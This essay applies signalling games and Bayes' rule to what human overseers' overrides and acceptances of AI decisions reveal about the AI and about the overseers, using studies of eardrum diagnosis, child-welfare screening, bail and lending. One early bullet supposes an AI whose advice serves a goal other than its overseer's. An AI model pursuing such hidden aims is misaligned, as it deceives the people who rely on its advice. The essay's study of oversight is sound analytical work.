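# Signalling models of human oversight: what overrides and acceptances of AI decisions reveal

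## Who decides, who watches and what can be inferred

Many organisations let an AI system propose a decision and leave a person, the overseer, to accept or replace it. An override is the overseer's choice to stop, reverse or replace the proposal, and an acceptance is the choice to let it stand. Either choice settles the case and also gives information to whoever sees it: an employer, a regulator, another overseer, or the AI system itself if its developers feed the choices back to it. Economists have modelled such inferences since *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) analysed what an employer can learn from a job applicant's education. Applied to oversight, these signalling models show when an observer can learn something from an override or an acceptance, and when there is nothing to learn.

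### One rejected diagnosis

Take a doctor looking at an image of a patient's eardrum. An AI system classifies the image as showing fluid in the middle ear. The doctor disagrees and records that there is none. A hospital manager later finds the entry in a list of overrides, the AI's developer receives it as a logged disagreement, and a colleague who uses the same tool hears about it from the doctor. The manager would like to know whether this doctor is good at her job. The developer wants to know if the classifier has a fault, and the colleague has to decide how far to trust it tomorrow. They are all working from one event, which could bear on any of five things:

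- The facts of the case. The doctor may have noticed something that the AI missed or never had access to. In the interviews behind *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, one physician raised the case of a suicide-risk tool that flags a patient, when the doctor has also talked to the patient and formed an impression from that.
- The AI's quality, meaning how often its advice is right in cases like this one.
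- The AI's intent, meaning what its advice is aimed at. For an eardrum classifier this hardly arises. It does arise for a system that might propose actions serving some goal other than the overseer's, and an overseer who suspects as much has reason to override advice that looks perfectly competent.
- The overseer's skill.
- The overseer's preferences. Perhaps this doctor minds needless treatment more than a missed case. Fear of a lawsuit also counts as a preference here, and it can push towards acceptance: the physicians in the same interviews were wary of the legal risk they would run when their own assessment departed from the AI's.

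People do judge doctors by whether they accept or reject an AI's advice. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, gave 2,808 participants a story about a cancer patient who was harmed after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice on dosage. Participants rated how reasonable the decision was on a seven-point scale. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, American laypeople gave the accepting doctor 5.45 and the rejecting doctor 4.74, and German physicians gave 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI had recommended a non-standard dose, the Americans' ratings were 5.16 and 5.03, which were not measurably different. Among the Americans, then, rejecting the AI hurt the doctor's standing measurably only when the AI had recommended the standard dose. Because the patient was harmed in every version, participants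 were judging only decisions that had already turned out badly.

### How far a choice should move an observer

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how evidence should change a belief, and its odds form is the easiest to use here. The odds of a hypothesis against a rival are the probability of the one divided by the probability of the other. For an observer who has just seen a choice:

odds after the choice = odds before the choice × likelihood ratio

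The likelihood ratio is the probability of the overseer's choice if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* says these ratios "carry the full import of the evidence". The rest of the observer's conclusion comes from what they believed beforehand.

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) provides counts to which this can be applied. Three professors of otology and ten residents diagnosed 100 eardrum images alone, then again three months later with an AI's classification visible. The doctor's first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of the 1,300 readings. On the second reading, the professors rejected the AI's classification in 26 of their 76 disagreements (34%), and the residents did so in 78 of their 423 (18%).

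An observer who sees one of these rejections without the doctor's name can estimate the probability that a professor made it. Before the observer sees the choice, the odds are 76 to 423, or about 0.18. The likelihood ratio for a rejection is 34% over 18%, or about 1.9. Multiplying the two gives odds of about one to three, which raises the probability from 15% to 25%. For an acceptance, the ratio is 66% over 82%, or about 0.8, which lowers the probability from 15% to 13%. The observer learns very little from an acceptance here because both groups mostly accept.

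The same rejections are stronger evidence about whether the AI was right. In 33 of the 104 rejections the doctor's final diagnosis was correct, so the AI's must have been wrong. In some of the other 71, the doctor and the AI may both have been wrong, in different ways. The AI misclassified five of the 100 images, which makes 65 readings across 13 doctors. In 16 of these the doctor accepted the AI's diagnosis after a disagreement, so at most 49 can have ended in rejection. The AI was therefore wrong in between 32% and 47% of rejections, compared with 4% of acceptances. This gives a likelihood ratio of between four and six in favour of an AI error. That is a large shift, but the AI was still right in more than half of the rejections because it was right so often to begin with.

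Seniority is a poor guide to which rejections to believe. Without the AI, professors diagnosed 79% of cases correctly, compared with 65% for senior residents and 54% for junior residents. Yet when professors rejected the AI, they were right in 11 of 26 cases, a rate similar to the senior residents' 14 of 30. Junior residents were right in only 8 of 48. These fractions are rough because the study included only three professors.

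A choice informs an observer about a hypothesis only if it is more or less probable under that hypothesis than under its rival. If a hospital's rules require doctors to override the AI's classification for every child under two, then an override on a one-year-old is equally probable whether the AI is good or bad and whether the doctor is skilled or not. The likelihood ratio is 1 in both cases, so the observer should not change their beliefs about the AI or the doctor.

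The result also depends on which hypotheses the manager compares. A manager who compares "this doctor is skilled" with "this doctor is unskilled" will get an answer from the formula even if the true explanation is that the doctor fears being sued. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that such calculations rank only the hypotheses someone has included.

### When the overseer knows who is watching

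The percentages above come from counting what doctors did in a study. A doctor who knows that her manager reads the list of overrides may behave differently, depending on what she expects the manager to conclude from it. The manager then can't look up the likelihoods as fixed numbers, because they depend on how the manager interprets overrides.

Signalling games deal with this circularity. In the basic version, described in Sobel's *Signaling Games* (2007), a sender has private information, called the sender's type, and chooses a signal. A receiver sees the signal but not the type, and acts on it. In the hospital, the doctor is the sender, her skill is her type, overriding or accepting is the signal, and the manager's action might be renewing her contract. If the players' preferences do not depend directly on which signal the sender chooses, the game is one of cheap talk. A remark in a comment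 box comes close to that, but an override usually doesn't, since it changes what happens to the patient.

The usual solution is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, break it into requirements, applied here to the doctor and the manager. The manager must have a belief about the doctor's type after each choice she might make, and must respond in the best way given that belief. The doctor must make the best choice for her type, given how the manager will respond. For any choice that doctors do make, the manager's belief must follow by Bayes' rule from how the different types actually behave. Neither can then gain by changing strategy alone, and the manager interprets the record accurately.

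Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 3*, of a game theory course at MIT, sorts these equilibria into separating, pooling and semi-separating. Imagine that half of all doctors are skilled, and look only at cases where the doctor disagrees with the AI:

- In a separating equilibrium, different types act differently. Skilled doctors override, unskilled doctors accept, and the manager can read skill straight off the record.
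- In a pooling equilibrium, all types act alike. Every doctor accepts, and the manager who started at 50% stays at 50%.
- In a semi-separating equilibrium, types act alike only some of the time. If skilled doctors always override and unskilled ones do so half the time, an override has a likelihood ratio of 2 and takes the manager from 50% to 67%. An acceptance can only have come from an unskilled doctor.

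Whether any of these patterns of behaviour is an equilibrium depends on the payoffs. The separating pattern looks fragile because, if overriding carries no penalty and marks a doctor as skilled, unskilled doctors have a reason to override too. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) presents a model in which low-skill workers sometimes do this.

### Why the cost has to differ

Spence showed that a signal can stop the copying if it costs the would-be copiers more. In his example, an employer cannot tell applicants worth 1 to the firm from applicants worth 2. Applicants can buy education, which does not affect their productivity. An amount y of education costs a less productive applicant y and a more productive one y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches some threshold and 1 to everyone else.

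If the threshold is 1.5, a less productive applicant who reaches it nets 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. She would get 1 with no education, so she doesn't pursue it. A more productive applicant nets 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so she does. Their choices confirm the employer's belief that educated applicants are more productive. Any threshold between 1 and 2 also separates the two groups.

If education costs both groups y, everyone weighs the same reward against the same cost and makes the same choice. Nobody reaches a threshold of 1.5, but everybody reaches one of 0.8, because 2 − 0.8 is more than 1. An employer who was paying 2 for educated workers soon finds that they are no better than the average applicant. Spence concludes that with one cost schedule for all, education "could never be an effective signal".

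A hospital might try to make overrides more meaningful by requiring a written justification for each one. If the form takes every doctor twenty minutes, and all of them care equally about the manager's opinion, it will deter strong and weak doctors alike. There will be fewer overrides, but the form will not help distinguish the doctors who make them. A form that takes five minutes for a doctor who has seen something specific and forty for one who is bluffing could help tell the two apart. Even then, the size of the burden matters. Spence shows that if education is available only in amounts of one or three units, the smaller amount fails to separate the groups and the larger is too burdensome for anyone to choose. Signalling can also leave every applicant worse off. With two groups of equal size and no signalling, everyone would earn 1.5, which is more than either group nets at the 1.5 threshold.

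Observed outcomes can also separate types, even when signals are costless. In Weitzner's model, workers can make any forecast freely, but the manager later sees whether it came true, and skilled workers are right more often. When there is no algorithm to follow or defy, honest forecasting is an equilibrium, and the manager learns about skill from the results.

### Overrides that nobody expected

In the ward where every doctor accepts, doctors who want to keep their jobs will go on accepting if the manager is convinced that only a careless doctor would override. No override then occurs that could contradict the manager. Spence noticed the same thing in his job market model. When no applicant acquires a given level of education, the employer has no data to test its beliefs about people who have it.

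Bayes' rule cannot determine what the manager should believe here, because an override has probability zero under every hypothesis and the likelihood ratio would be zero divided by zero. The definition of equilibrium therefore allows the manager almost any belief, which is why signalling games tend to have many equilibria. *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (Cho and Kreps, 1987) proposed restricting these beliefs. Under its best-known restriction, the intuitive criterion, the receiver assigns zero probability to any type that could not have gained from the unexpected move, however favourably the receiver interpreted it.

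Spence's numbers illustrate it. Suppose nobody gets any education and everyone earns 1.5, and then one applicant appears with 0.75 units of education. A less productive applicant could net at most 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 by doing this, which is less than the 1.5 she already earned. A more productive one could net 2 − 0.375 = 1.625. The employer should therefore conclude that the applicant is from the more productive group. Once applicants expect that conclusion, the more productive ones gain by getting education, so the situation in which nobody gets it is no longer an equilibrium.

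Wolitzky mentions another solution, assuming that receivers observe signals with some noise, so that no observation is impossible. This is arguably the more natural assumption for oversight records, because people sometimes click the wrong button. If one reading in a thousand ends in an accidental override regardless of the doctor's skill, and no doctor on the ward overrides on purpose, then a manager who finds an override should attribute it to a slip and not revise the doctor's reputation.

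### Three questions to ask of any model

The doctor, the developer and the AI can each hold private information. The doctor knows what she saw in the image and has some idea of her own skill. The developer may know the classifier's error rate when she doesn't. In some models, the AI also has information that its overseer lacks.

A manager who observes only the override can infer less than one who also learns, months later, what was wrong with the ear. The observer can also be the AI, as in the off-switch game of Benavoli and colleagues, where a human is the sender and a machine tries to learn the human's preferences.

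What an observer can infer from a log entry depends partly on what the overseer wants that observer to believe. The doctor has good reason to want the developer to know when the classifier is faulty, because she has to work with it. But she would like her manager to think she is skilled whether or not she is. The same log entry can therefore give the developer good evidence and the manager much weaker evidence.

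## What an override says about the AI when the overseer is not trying to impress anyone

Suppose the doctor with the eardrum images has no manager to think about and doesn't consider that anyone might judge her skill by her overrides. She overrides the classifier when that seems better on balance, given the patient's health and her own time and effort. Many overseers do care how they look, and *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) found this even where nobody's pay depended on it. Without that motive, it is simpler for the classifier's developer to infer from the doctor's choices how often the classifier is wrong.

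### A model with three numbers

Let e be the AI's error rate, the share of cases in which its proposal is wrong. The catch rate d is the probability that the overseer overrides when the AI is wrong, and the false-alarm rate f is the probability that she overrides when it is right. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) also treats oversight as a signal detection task, like a radar operator's task of telling aircraft from noise.

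Wrong proposals that she overrides make up a share ed of all cases, and right proposals that she overrides make up (1 − e)f. Adding the two gives

probability of an override = f + e(d − f)

If d equals f, the override rate does not depend on the error rate, so the developer learns nothing about the AI's quality from overrides, as with the hospital rule that required an override for every child under two. The further d rises above f, the more the override rate depends on e. d can also be lower than f, in which case each override is a small piece of evidence in the AI's favour.

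Suppose the developer thinks the classifier is equally likely to be good, with errors in 5% of cases, or poor, with errors in 20%. The doctor overrides 60% of wrong proposals and 2% of correct ones. She will then override a good classifier in 0.60 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95 = 4.9% of cases and a poor one in 0.60 × 0.20 + 0.02 × 0.80 = 13.6%. An override therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2.8 in favour of the classifier being poor, and a single override raises the developer's probability that it is poor from 50% to about 74%.

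An acceptance changes the developer's belief much less than an override does. The doctor accepts 95.1% of the good AI's proposals and 86.4% of the poor one's, a ratio of 1.1, so one acceptance raises the developer's probability that the AI is the good one from 50% to about 52%. It takes about eleven acceptances to offset one override. Even if the doctor caught every error and never raised a false alarm, an acceptance would raise that probability only to 54%, because both AIs are right most of the time and she would accept most proposals from either.

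An override's likelihood ratio also cannot exceed the ratio of the two error rates, which is 4 here. It depends on d and f only through d/f, so a doctor with no false alarms reaches that limit even if she catches only one error in ten. If a doctor catches 60% of errors but also rejects 30% of correct proposals, her override raises the developer's probability that the AI is the more error-prone type only to 53%.

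The same override is better evidence about the patient than about the classifier. Before the doctor chooses, the developer should estimate a 12.5% chance of an error in this case, the average of 5% and 20%. An override raises that estimate to 81%, and an acceptance lowers it to between 5% and 6%.

The counts from Yi and colleagues' eardrum study put the catch rate, d, between 51% and 75%, which includes the 60% assumed above, and the false-alarm rate, f, at around 5%, which is higher than the assumed 2%. Other overseers do worse. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. People disagreed with the AI at first in about a third of cases. They then kept their own answer 80% of the time if the AI was wrong, and 66% of the time if it was right. The AI was right in 77%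 of all cases. If people who agree with the AI from the start never override it, these figures imply a catch rate of about 45% and a false-alarm rate of about 18%. One override from such a person would move the developer's belief from 50% to only 55%.

Most of that modest amount comes from people's first, unaided answers. These differed from the AI's advice in about 57% of cases where the advice was wrong and 27% where it was right, a ratio of 2.1. People's decisions to keep disagreeing after seeing the advice contribute a further factor of only 1.2.

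### One override rate, several explanations

Developers and managers usually see an override rate rather than a single override. Suppose the doctor overrode 4.9% of proposals. That rate fits the good AI and the doctor described above. It fits the poor AI equally well if she catches only 16.5% of its errors, since 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.145 = 0.049, and it also fits a flawless AI if she rejects 4.9% of its correct proposals.

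Collecting more of the same data does not help. Ten thousand decisions would measure the 4.9% very precisely and leave all three explanations standing, because there is one equation and three unknowns. A developer who knew d and f could solve it for the error rate:

e = (override rate − f) / (d − f)

With the right values, this gives 0.029/0.58, or 5%. But if the developer has assumed a false-alarm rate of 2% and the true rate is 4%, the true error rate is only 1.6%. Estimating d and f accurately requires auditing accepted cases as well as overridden ones.

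Trends in the override rate are no more reliable. If a software update makes the classifier four times as error-prone in the same month that the clinic gets busier and the doctor's catch rate drops from 60% to 16.5%, the override rate will not change.

### What moves the overseer's threshold

Neither d nor f is a fixed trait of a person. In signal detection theory the overseer has some evidence that the AI is wrong, and she overrides when that evidence is strong enough. How well her evidence separates wrong proposals from right ones is her sensitivity. How much of it she demands is her threshold. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the best threshold for someone checking AI-assisted work, and in the terms used here *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) has her override when the likelihood ratio of her evidence exceeds

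(chance the AI is right / chance it is wrong) × (cost of a needless override / cost of a missed error)

where each cost includes the benefit she forgoes by making the mistake.

The usual version of the theory assumes bell-shaped curves of equal width. In that version, a catch rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 2% correspond to a threshold of about 8. If the AI errs in 5% of cases, the odds that it is right are 19 to 1, so this threshold suits a doctor who considers a missed error 2.4 times as bad as a needless override. The table compares her with two colleagues who see as much in the images as she does. The one more reluctant to override considers a needless override 2.5 times as bad as a missed error, while the one readier to override considers a missed error about 25 times as bad as a needless override.

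| Overseer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Overrides of good AI | Overrides of poor AI | Chance AI is poor after an override | Chance AI is good after an acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | 30% | 0.2% | 1.7% | 6.2% | 78% | 51% |
| As above | 60% | 2% | 4.9% | 13.6% | 74% | 52% |
| Ready | 90% | 15% | 19% | 30% | 61% | 54% |

The doctor who readily disagrees overrides the good AI more often than the reluctant doctor overrides the poor one. A developer who ranked clinics by override rate could therefore mistake the better AI for the worse. When disagreeing becomes harder for doctors, they override less often, and the developer learns more from each override and less from each acceptance.

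So far the doctor has used the same threshold for both AIs, as she would if she knew no more about their quality than the developer does. If she has learned that hers is the poor one, her threshold under the formula falls from 8 to about 1.7. She will then catch 82% of errors, raise false alarms on 8% of correct proposals, and override 23% of the time. If the developer knows that she adjusts like this, one override will raise his estimate from 50% to 83%. This is above the 80% ceiling that applies when d and f are fixed, because the override now reflects what she has learned about the classifier in general as well as what she saw in this ear.

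The way software presents advice can also shift a threshold. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. People who saw an AI's recommendation needed less evidence to say yes than people who worked alone, and those who also saw an explanation needed less still. Accuracy did not differ measurably, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the change. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling true themes from false ones, but their thresholds were no different. The threshold for finding a theme isn't quite the same as the threshold for overriding an AI.

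An overseer's effort affects her sensitivity. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) breaks monitoring down into having the relevant information, noticing it and interpreting it correctly, and lists poor attention, motivation and training among the obstacles. Effort also depends on how good the AI is. In Dell'Acqua's model of recruiters, from *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, people have less reason to stay attentive as the AI gets better. Suppose a careful check takes the doctor one minute, catches 60% of errors, and saves ten minutes for each error caught. With the poor AI, a check saves 0.20 × 0.6 × 10 = 1.2 minutes on average, more than the minute it takes. With the good AI it saves only 0.3 minutes, so she stops checking. If the good AI later deteriorates, she may not be checking, in which case overrides will stay rare despite the extra errors.

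### When a mistake against advice hurts more

A recommendation can also change what the overseer wants. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a decision-maker who chooses between a safe action and a risky one, such as a doctor who can order a further test or send the patient home. The doctor's loss is a from a needless test and b from a missed disease. Without a recommendation, she sends the patient home if the probability of disease is at most a/(a + b).

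Now suppose an algorithm recommends the test. If she sends the patient home anyway and the disease turns up, she suffers an additional loss Δ for going against the advice, so her cut-off drops to a/(a + b + Δ). If a, b and Δ all equal 1, it falls from one half to one third. She now tests a patient with a 40% risk, whom she would have sent home on her own judgement.

McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons for Δ. The first is that a bad outcome is harder to defend in an audit or malpractice case if the doctor had ignored a recommendation. The second comes from prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes against a reference point and feel losses more than equal gains. If the recommended action sets the reference point and losses count twice as much as gains, Δ equals the ordinary loss from the error, as in the numbers just used.

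The main example is simple enough that d and f can be calculated. The doctor and the algorithm each have a number drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the patient is ill if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. The algorithm recommends a test when its number is above one half. A quarter of the tests it recommends are needless.

- With no additional cost, the doctor overrides when her number is at most 1/4. She catches 75% of the needless recommendations and wrongly rejects 8% of the sound ones, for an override rate of 25%.
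- With Δ equal to 1, she overrides only up to 1/6. The catch rate falls to 56%, the false-alarm rate to 4% and the override rate to 17%.

Her overrides are now more reliable, with 83% of them correct instead of 75%, but she gets more of these cases wrong overall (13.9%, up from 12.5%) because she ignores some of what she privately knows. A developer who saw the override rate drop to 17% and still assumed the original d and f would calculate that 12.5% of the recommendations were needless, half the true figure.

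In this version, a doctor who is certain the advice is wrong will still reject it, since Δ applies only to mistakes. McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a burden that falls on every departure from the advice, right or wrong, such as the twenty-minute form in the hospital example. If that burden is heavy enough, she will accept advice she knows is wrong, and her acceptances become even weaker evidence.

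Field evidence is consistent with recommendations changing the downsides of a decision for the person making it. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases, and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases.

### Child-welfare scores that were wrong by accident

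To estimate d and f outside a laboratory, researchers need an independent way to tell when the AI was wrong. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided one. Call workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports to investigate, and from August 2016 they saw a risk score from 1 to 20 for most families. When the score for the risk that a child would have to leave home reached 18, the software labelled the investigation mandatory, and a worker who disagreed needed a supervisor's approval. The fault sometimes fed the model zeros in place of real data, so workers saw some scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions, using data on 11,802 reports.

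Workers overrode 34% of all the mandatory labels they saw and 43% of those that were there by mistake. The catch rate, d, was therefore 43%, and the false-alarm rate, f, was below 34%. If a quarter of the labels had been mistaken, for instance, f would have been 31%. So d was higher than f, but not by a wide margin.

Workers did better with scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose real score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. The extra investigations seem to have been warranted, since after investigating, social workers accepted more than half of the underestimated families for services, but only 15% of the other families in that range.

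The workers may have judged the risk to be high from the call and the family's records, whatever the score was, without noticing that anything was wrong with the software. A developer can learn the same thing about the AI either way, because the workers still departed from the score more often when it was wrong.

More importantly, "wrong" here means different from what the model would have calculated with the right inputs. A correctly calculated score can still misjudge a family, and the county expected workers to consider things the score leaves out, including the call itself. Some of the apparent false alarms must therefore have been good decisions. Workers were also well placed to catch this fault, because they could still see the correct records and had learned the job before the score existed. A catch rate estimated from missing inputs may greatly overstate how often workers catch errors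 that arise from something neither they nor the model knows.

The service outcomes are also incomplete. When a worker decided against investigating, no social worker visited, so nobody found out whether overriding a mandatory label had left a child in danger.

### Bail judges who do worse than their algorithm

The same gap is far larger in bail decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant before trial. Judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. By law, their only aim was to prevent pretrial misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, while releasing most defendants. But detained defendants have no opportunity for misconduct, so their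 outcomes are missing.

Angelova and colleagues addressed this by using the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases almost at random. The judges therefore saw similar defendants on average, but some released far more than others. The researchers plotted the judges' release rates against the misconduct of those they released, then extended the line to a release rate of 100%. They estimated that if a judge released everybody, 14.7% would miss court or be arrested again. They repeated this for defendants below each risk score to estimate how the algorithm would have performed at any given release rate. They could then compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that strictness alone did not count against a judge.

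They estimate that 90% of the judges do worse than the algorithm when they override it, and the other 10% do better. On average, the overrides raise misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of judges do worse than they would by releasing the same number of defendants at random (standard error 14 points).

In the model, the overrides of nine judges in ten can still be evidence against the algorithm, even if they make decisions worse on average. When a judge and an algorithm release the same number of people, the judge does worse if more than half of her overrides are wrong, which means that (1 − e)f is larger than ed. With an error rate of 20%, this happens whenever she is less than four times as likely to override the algorithm when it is wrong as when it is right (d < 4f). In Berger and colleagues' datasets, people overrode right advice more often than wrong advice, roughly 14 times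 per hundred cases compared with 10, because right advice was so common. Yet they were two and a half times as likely to override the AI when it was wrong as when it was right.

Doing worse than random release is more damaging. A judge who partly follows a useful algorithm should beat random release for that reason alone. If she doesn't, she must override at least one of the two recommendations more often when the algorithm is right than when it is wrong, which means d is below f. For such a judge, some overrides are weak evidence that the algorithm was right. The overall averages also suggest this pattern. Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9% went on to commit misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if the judges had released everyone.

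Override rates would not have revealed any of this, because Angelova and colleagues found no significant relationship between how often judges overrode the algorithm and how well they did it. The better judges seemed to make good use of information that the algorithm lacked. The weaker ones detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) also found, in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain just before the vote and went back to normal soon after. An observer could have mistaken the extra acceptances for a temporary improvement in the algorithm.

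All of these performance estimates depend on the random assignment of cases and on the extended lines. Without them, the researchers could only have assumed the best or the worst about every detained defendant, and the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. A more cautious method extends the lines only as far as the most lenient judge and assumes the best or worst about the remainder. It still puts the share at 87% or more. The results were similar when the researchers weighted misconduct by its cost to society, which makes it less likely that the weaker judges were merely pursuing a different goal.

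### Loan officers who overrode selectively

In some settings, overrides improve on a good algorithm. In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), the information systems researcher Tian Lu described a field experiment that varied how much information loan evaluators had and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons. According to the journal editors' summary in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, people and the algorithm together did better than either alone in all four versions. Lu says that the algorithm was already highly accurate, that the gains came from correcting a fairly small number of mistakes, and that evaluators who disagreed with it too much made decisions worse.

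Given the algorithm's accuracy, the evaluators' d must have been many times their f. If the algorithm was wrong about 5% of loans and both kinds of mistake were equally costly, overrides would have helped only if d was more than 19 times f. Lu gives no error rates, so the 5% is only an example.

Showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons did not make them disagree much more often, but it made their overrides more accurate, because they could spot cases in which the reasons did not fit together. Overrides in a real workplace can therefore become more accurate without becoming much more frequent, and a bank that tracked only their number would miss the improvement. Suppose an algorithm is wrong in 5% of cases. If evaluators override 30% of its errors and 3.6% of its correct decisions, they override 4.9% of all cases, but only 31% of those overrides are correct and they do more harm than good.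 If evaluators instead override 60% of its errors and 2% of its correct decisions, the override rate is still 4.9%, but 61% of the overrides are correct and they help.

The same editors describe experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues that may explain why reasons help so much. People tended to mix their own forecast and the algorithm's in fixed proportions, whether or not they knew something the algorithm didn't. This keeps d too low when their private information is valuable and f too high when it isn't. Telling people which inputs the algorithm used reduced the problem.

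Private information also matters in small-business lending. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *The Value of Man in AI + Man* that loan officers added more to profits beyond the AI's recommendations when they gathered and used more soft information, which is hard to record as data. They added less when they were mentally tired or averse to algorithms. The same officer's overrides may therefore deserve more weight in the morning than at the end of a long day.

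Lu also reports that the evaluators' corrections reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing approvals of borrowers who later defaulted. A bank could not easily confirm the drop in wrongful rejections from its ordinary records, because rejected applicants have no loan to repay.

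## Overriding or following the AI to look skilled

When a manager judges overseers by their overrides, they have a reason to override or accept the AI's decision that has nothing to do with the case. Economists call this a reputational concern, a wish to be thought skilled that can keep someone from making the best decision. In *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, Weitzner finds that this concern makes people override an AI too often, but in older models of investment managers and expert advisers, it makes people copy others or avoid risk.

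### A forecaster with an algorithm

One of Weitzner's examples is an employee in a company's treasury department. Suppose she has to forecast whether cash flow will rise or fall next quarter, and the two are equally likely. Her private hunch is right with probability v_L if she is low-skill and with a higher probability, v_H, if she is high-skill. An algorithm's forecast is right with probability α, and its mistakes are unrelated to hers. Half of all workers are high-skill, and each worker knows which type she is.

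The worker sees the algorithm's forecast and then submits her own. If the two differ, she has overridden the algorithm. Her manager sees both forecasts and, later, the outcome. He then revises his estimate of the probability that she is high-skill. She cares only about making that estimate as high as possible.

Weitzner assumes that v_L is above one half and that α lies between v_L and v_H. The company therefore does best if high-skill workers report their own hunches and low-skill workers repeat the algorithm's forecast. He proves his results for any accuracies in this order. The example below uses v_L = 0.6, α = 0.8 and v_H = 0.9 to show how large the effects can be. Weitzner's paper doesn't include these values or the results below, which come from putting the values into his equations.

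When a low-skill worker's hunch contradicts the algorithm, the hunch is right only 27% of the time, because only the hunch is right in 12% of all cases (0.2 × 0.6) and only the algorithm is right in 32% (0.8 × 0.4). A high-skill worker's contradicting hunch is right 69% of the time. If everyone used the algorithm efficiently, 85% of forecasts would be right.

The example shows why honest forecasting is an equilibrium when there is no algorithm. If everyone reports her hunch, a correct forecast raises the manager's estimate from 50% to 60%, and a wrong one lowers it to 20%. Even a low-skill worker's hunch is right more often than not, so she can expect an estimate of 44% if she reports it, compared with 36% if she reports the opposite. With honest reports, 75% of forecasts are right. As in any cheap-talk game, there is also an equilibrium in which forecasts mean nothing and the manager ignores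 them.

### Why efficient use is not an equilibrium

If workers had the algorithm again and the manager expected them to use it efficiently, he would expect only high-skill workers to override it. A single override would therefore convince him that a worker is high-skill, whether or not her forecast came true. If she agreed with the algorithm, he would put the probability that she is high-skill at 47% after a correct forecast and 9% after a wrong one.

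Every worker would prefer 100%, so low-skill workers would start overriding even when their own hunch agreed with the algorithm, and the manager's expectation would be wrong. The same argument holds for any accuracies in Weitzner's order, so efficient use is never an equilibrium.

Weitzner distinguishes overriding an algorithm from Spence's education example, where education works as a signal because it is a greater burden for some people than for others. Overriding burdens nobody, but it can still reveal something about skill because a high-skill worker has better reason to trust a hunch that contradicts the algorithm.

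### How often low-skill workers give way

Weitzner shows that exactly one equilibrium exists in which a correct forecast always earns a better reputation than a wrong one. In this equilibrium, high-skill workers always report their hunch. Low-skill workers report theirs when it matches the algorithm's forecast, but when it doesn't, they follow the algorithm with probability γ and otherwise override it.

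A low-skill worker will only mix like this if both choices leave her equally well off, and that condition determines γ. If she almost always followed the algorithm, overrides would come mainly from high-skill workers and would be worth copying. If she almost never did, an override would do little for her reputation, and she would be better off with the more accurate forecast. In the example the balance is at γ = 0.45, so low-skill workers follow the algorithm in about 45% of disagreements. The manager's estimates that a worker is high-skill are then:

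| Worker's choice | Forecast turns out right | Forecast turns out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Override | 73% | 31% |
| Acceptance | 54% | 13% |

A low-skill worker who disagrees with the algorithm can expect an estimate of about 43% whether she overrides it or accepts its decision. An override is more likely to be wrong, but a wrong override lowers the estimate much less than a wrong acceptance, because a high-skill worker rarely has the same wrong idea as the algorithm.

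Weitzner thinks this can happen without workers choosing at random whether to override. If low-skill workers vary slightly in accuracy, those above some threshold can override the AI and those below it can follow it, with much the same result overall.

In this equilibrium 79.5% of forecasts are right. Efficient use of the algorithm would get 85% right, and the algorithm alone gets 80%, so the company would do slightly better by ignoring its workers, even though some of them forecast better than the algorithm.

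Weitzner's Proposition 5 is worded with an inequality reversed. It states that the algorithm alone can do better than workers using it when the workers' average accuracy is above the algorithm's, but his proof and numerical example show that this can happen only when their average accuracy is below the algorithm's, α. In the example, low-skill workers are right 55% of the time, the algorithm 60% and high-skill workers 62%. Low-skill workers follow the algorithm in about 1.5% of disagreements, and 58.5% of all forecasts are right. At worst, posturing leads low-skill workers to rely on their own hunches, so overall accuracy never drops below what the workers would achieve unaided.

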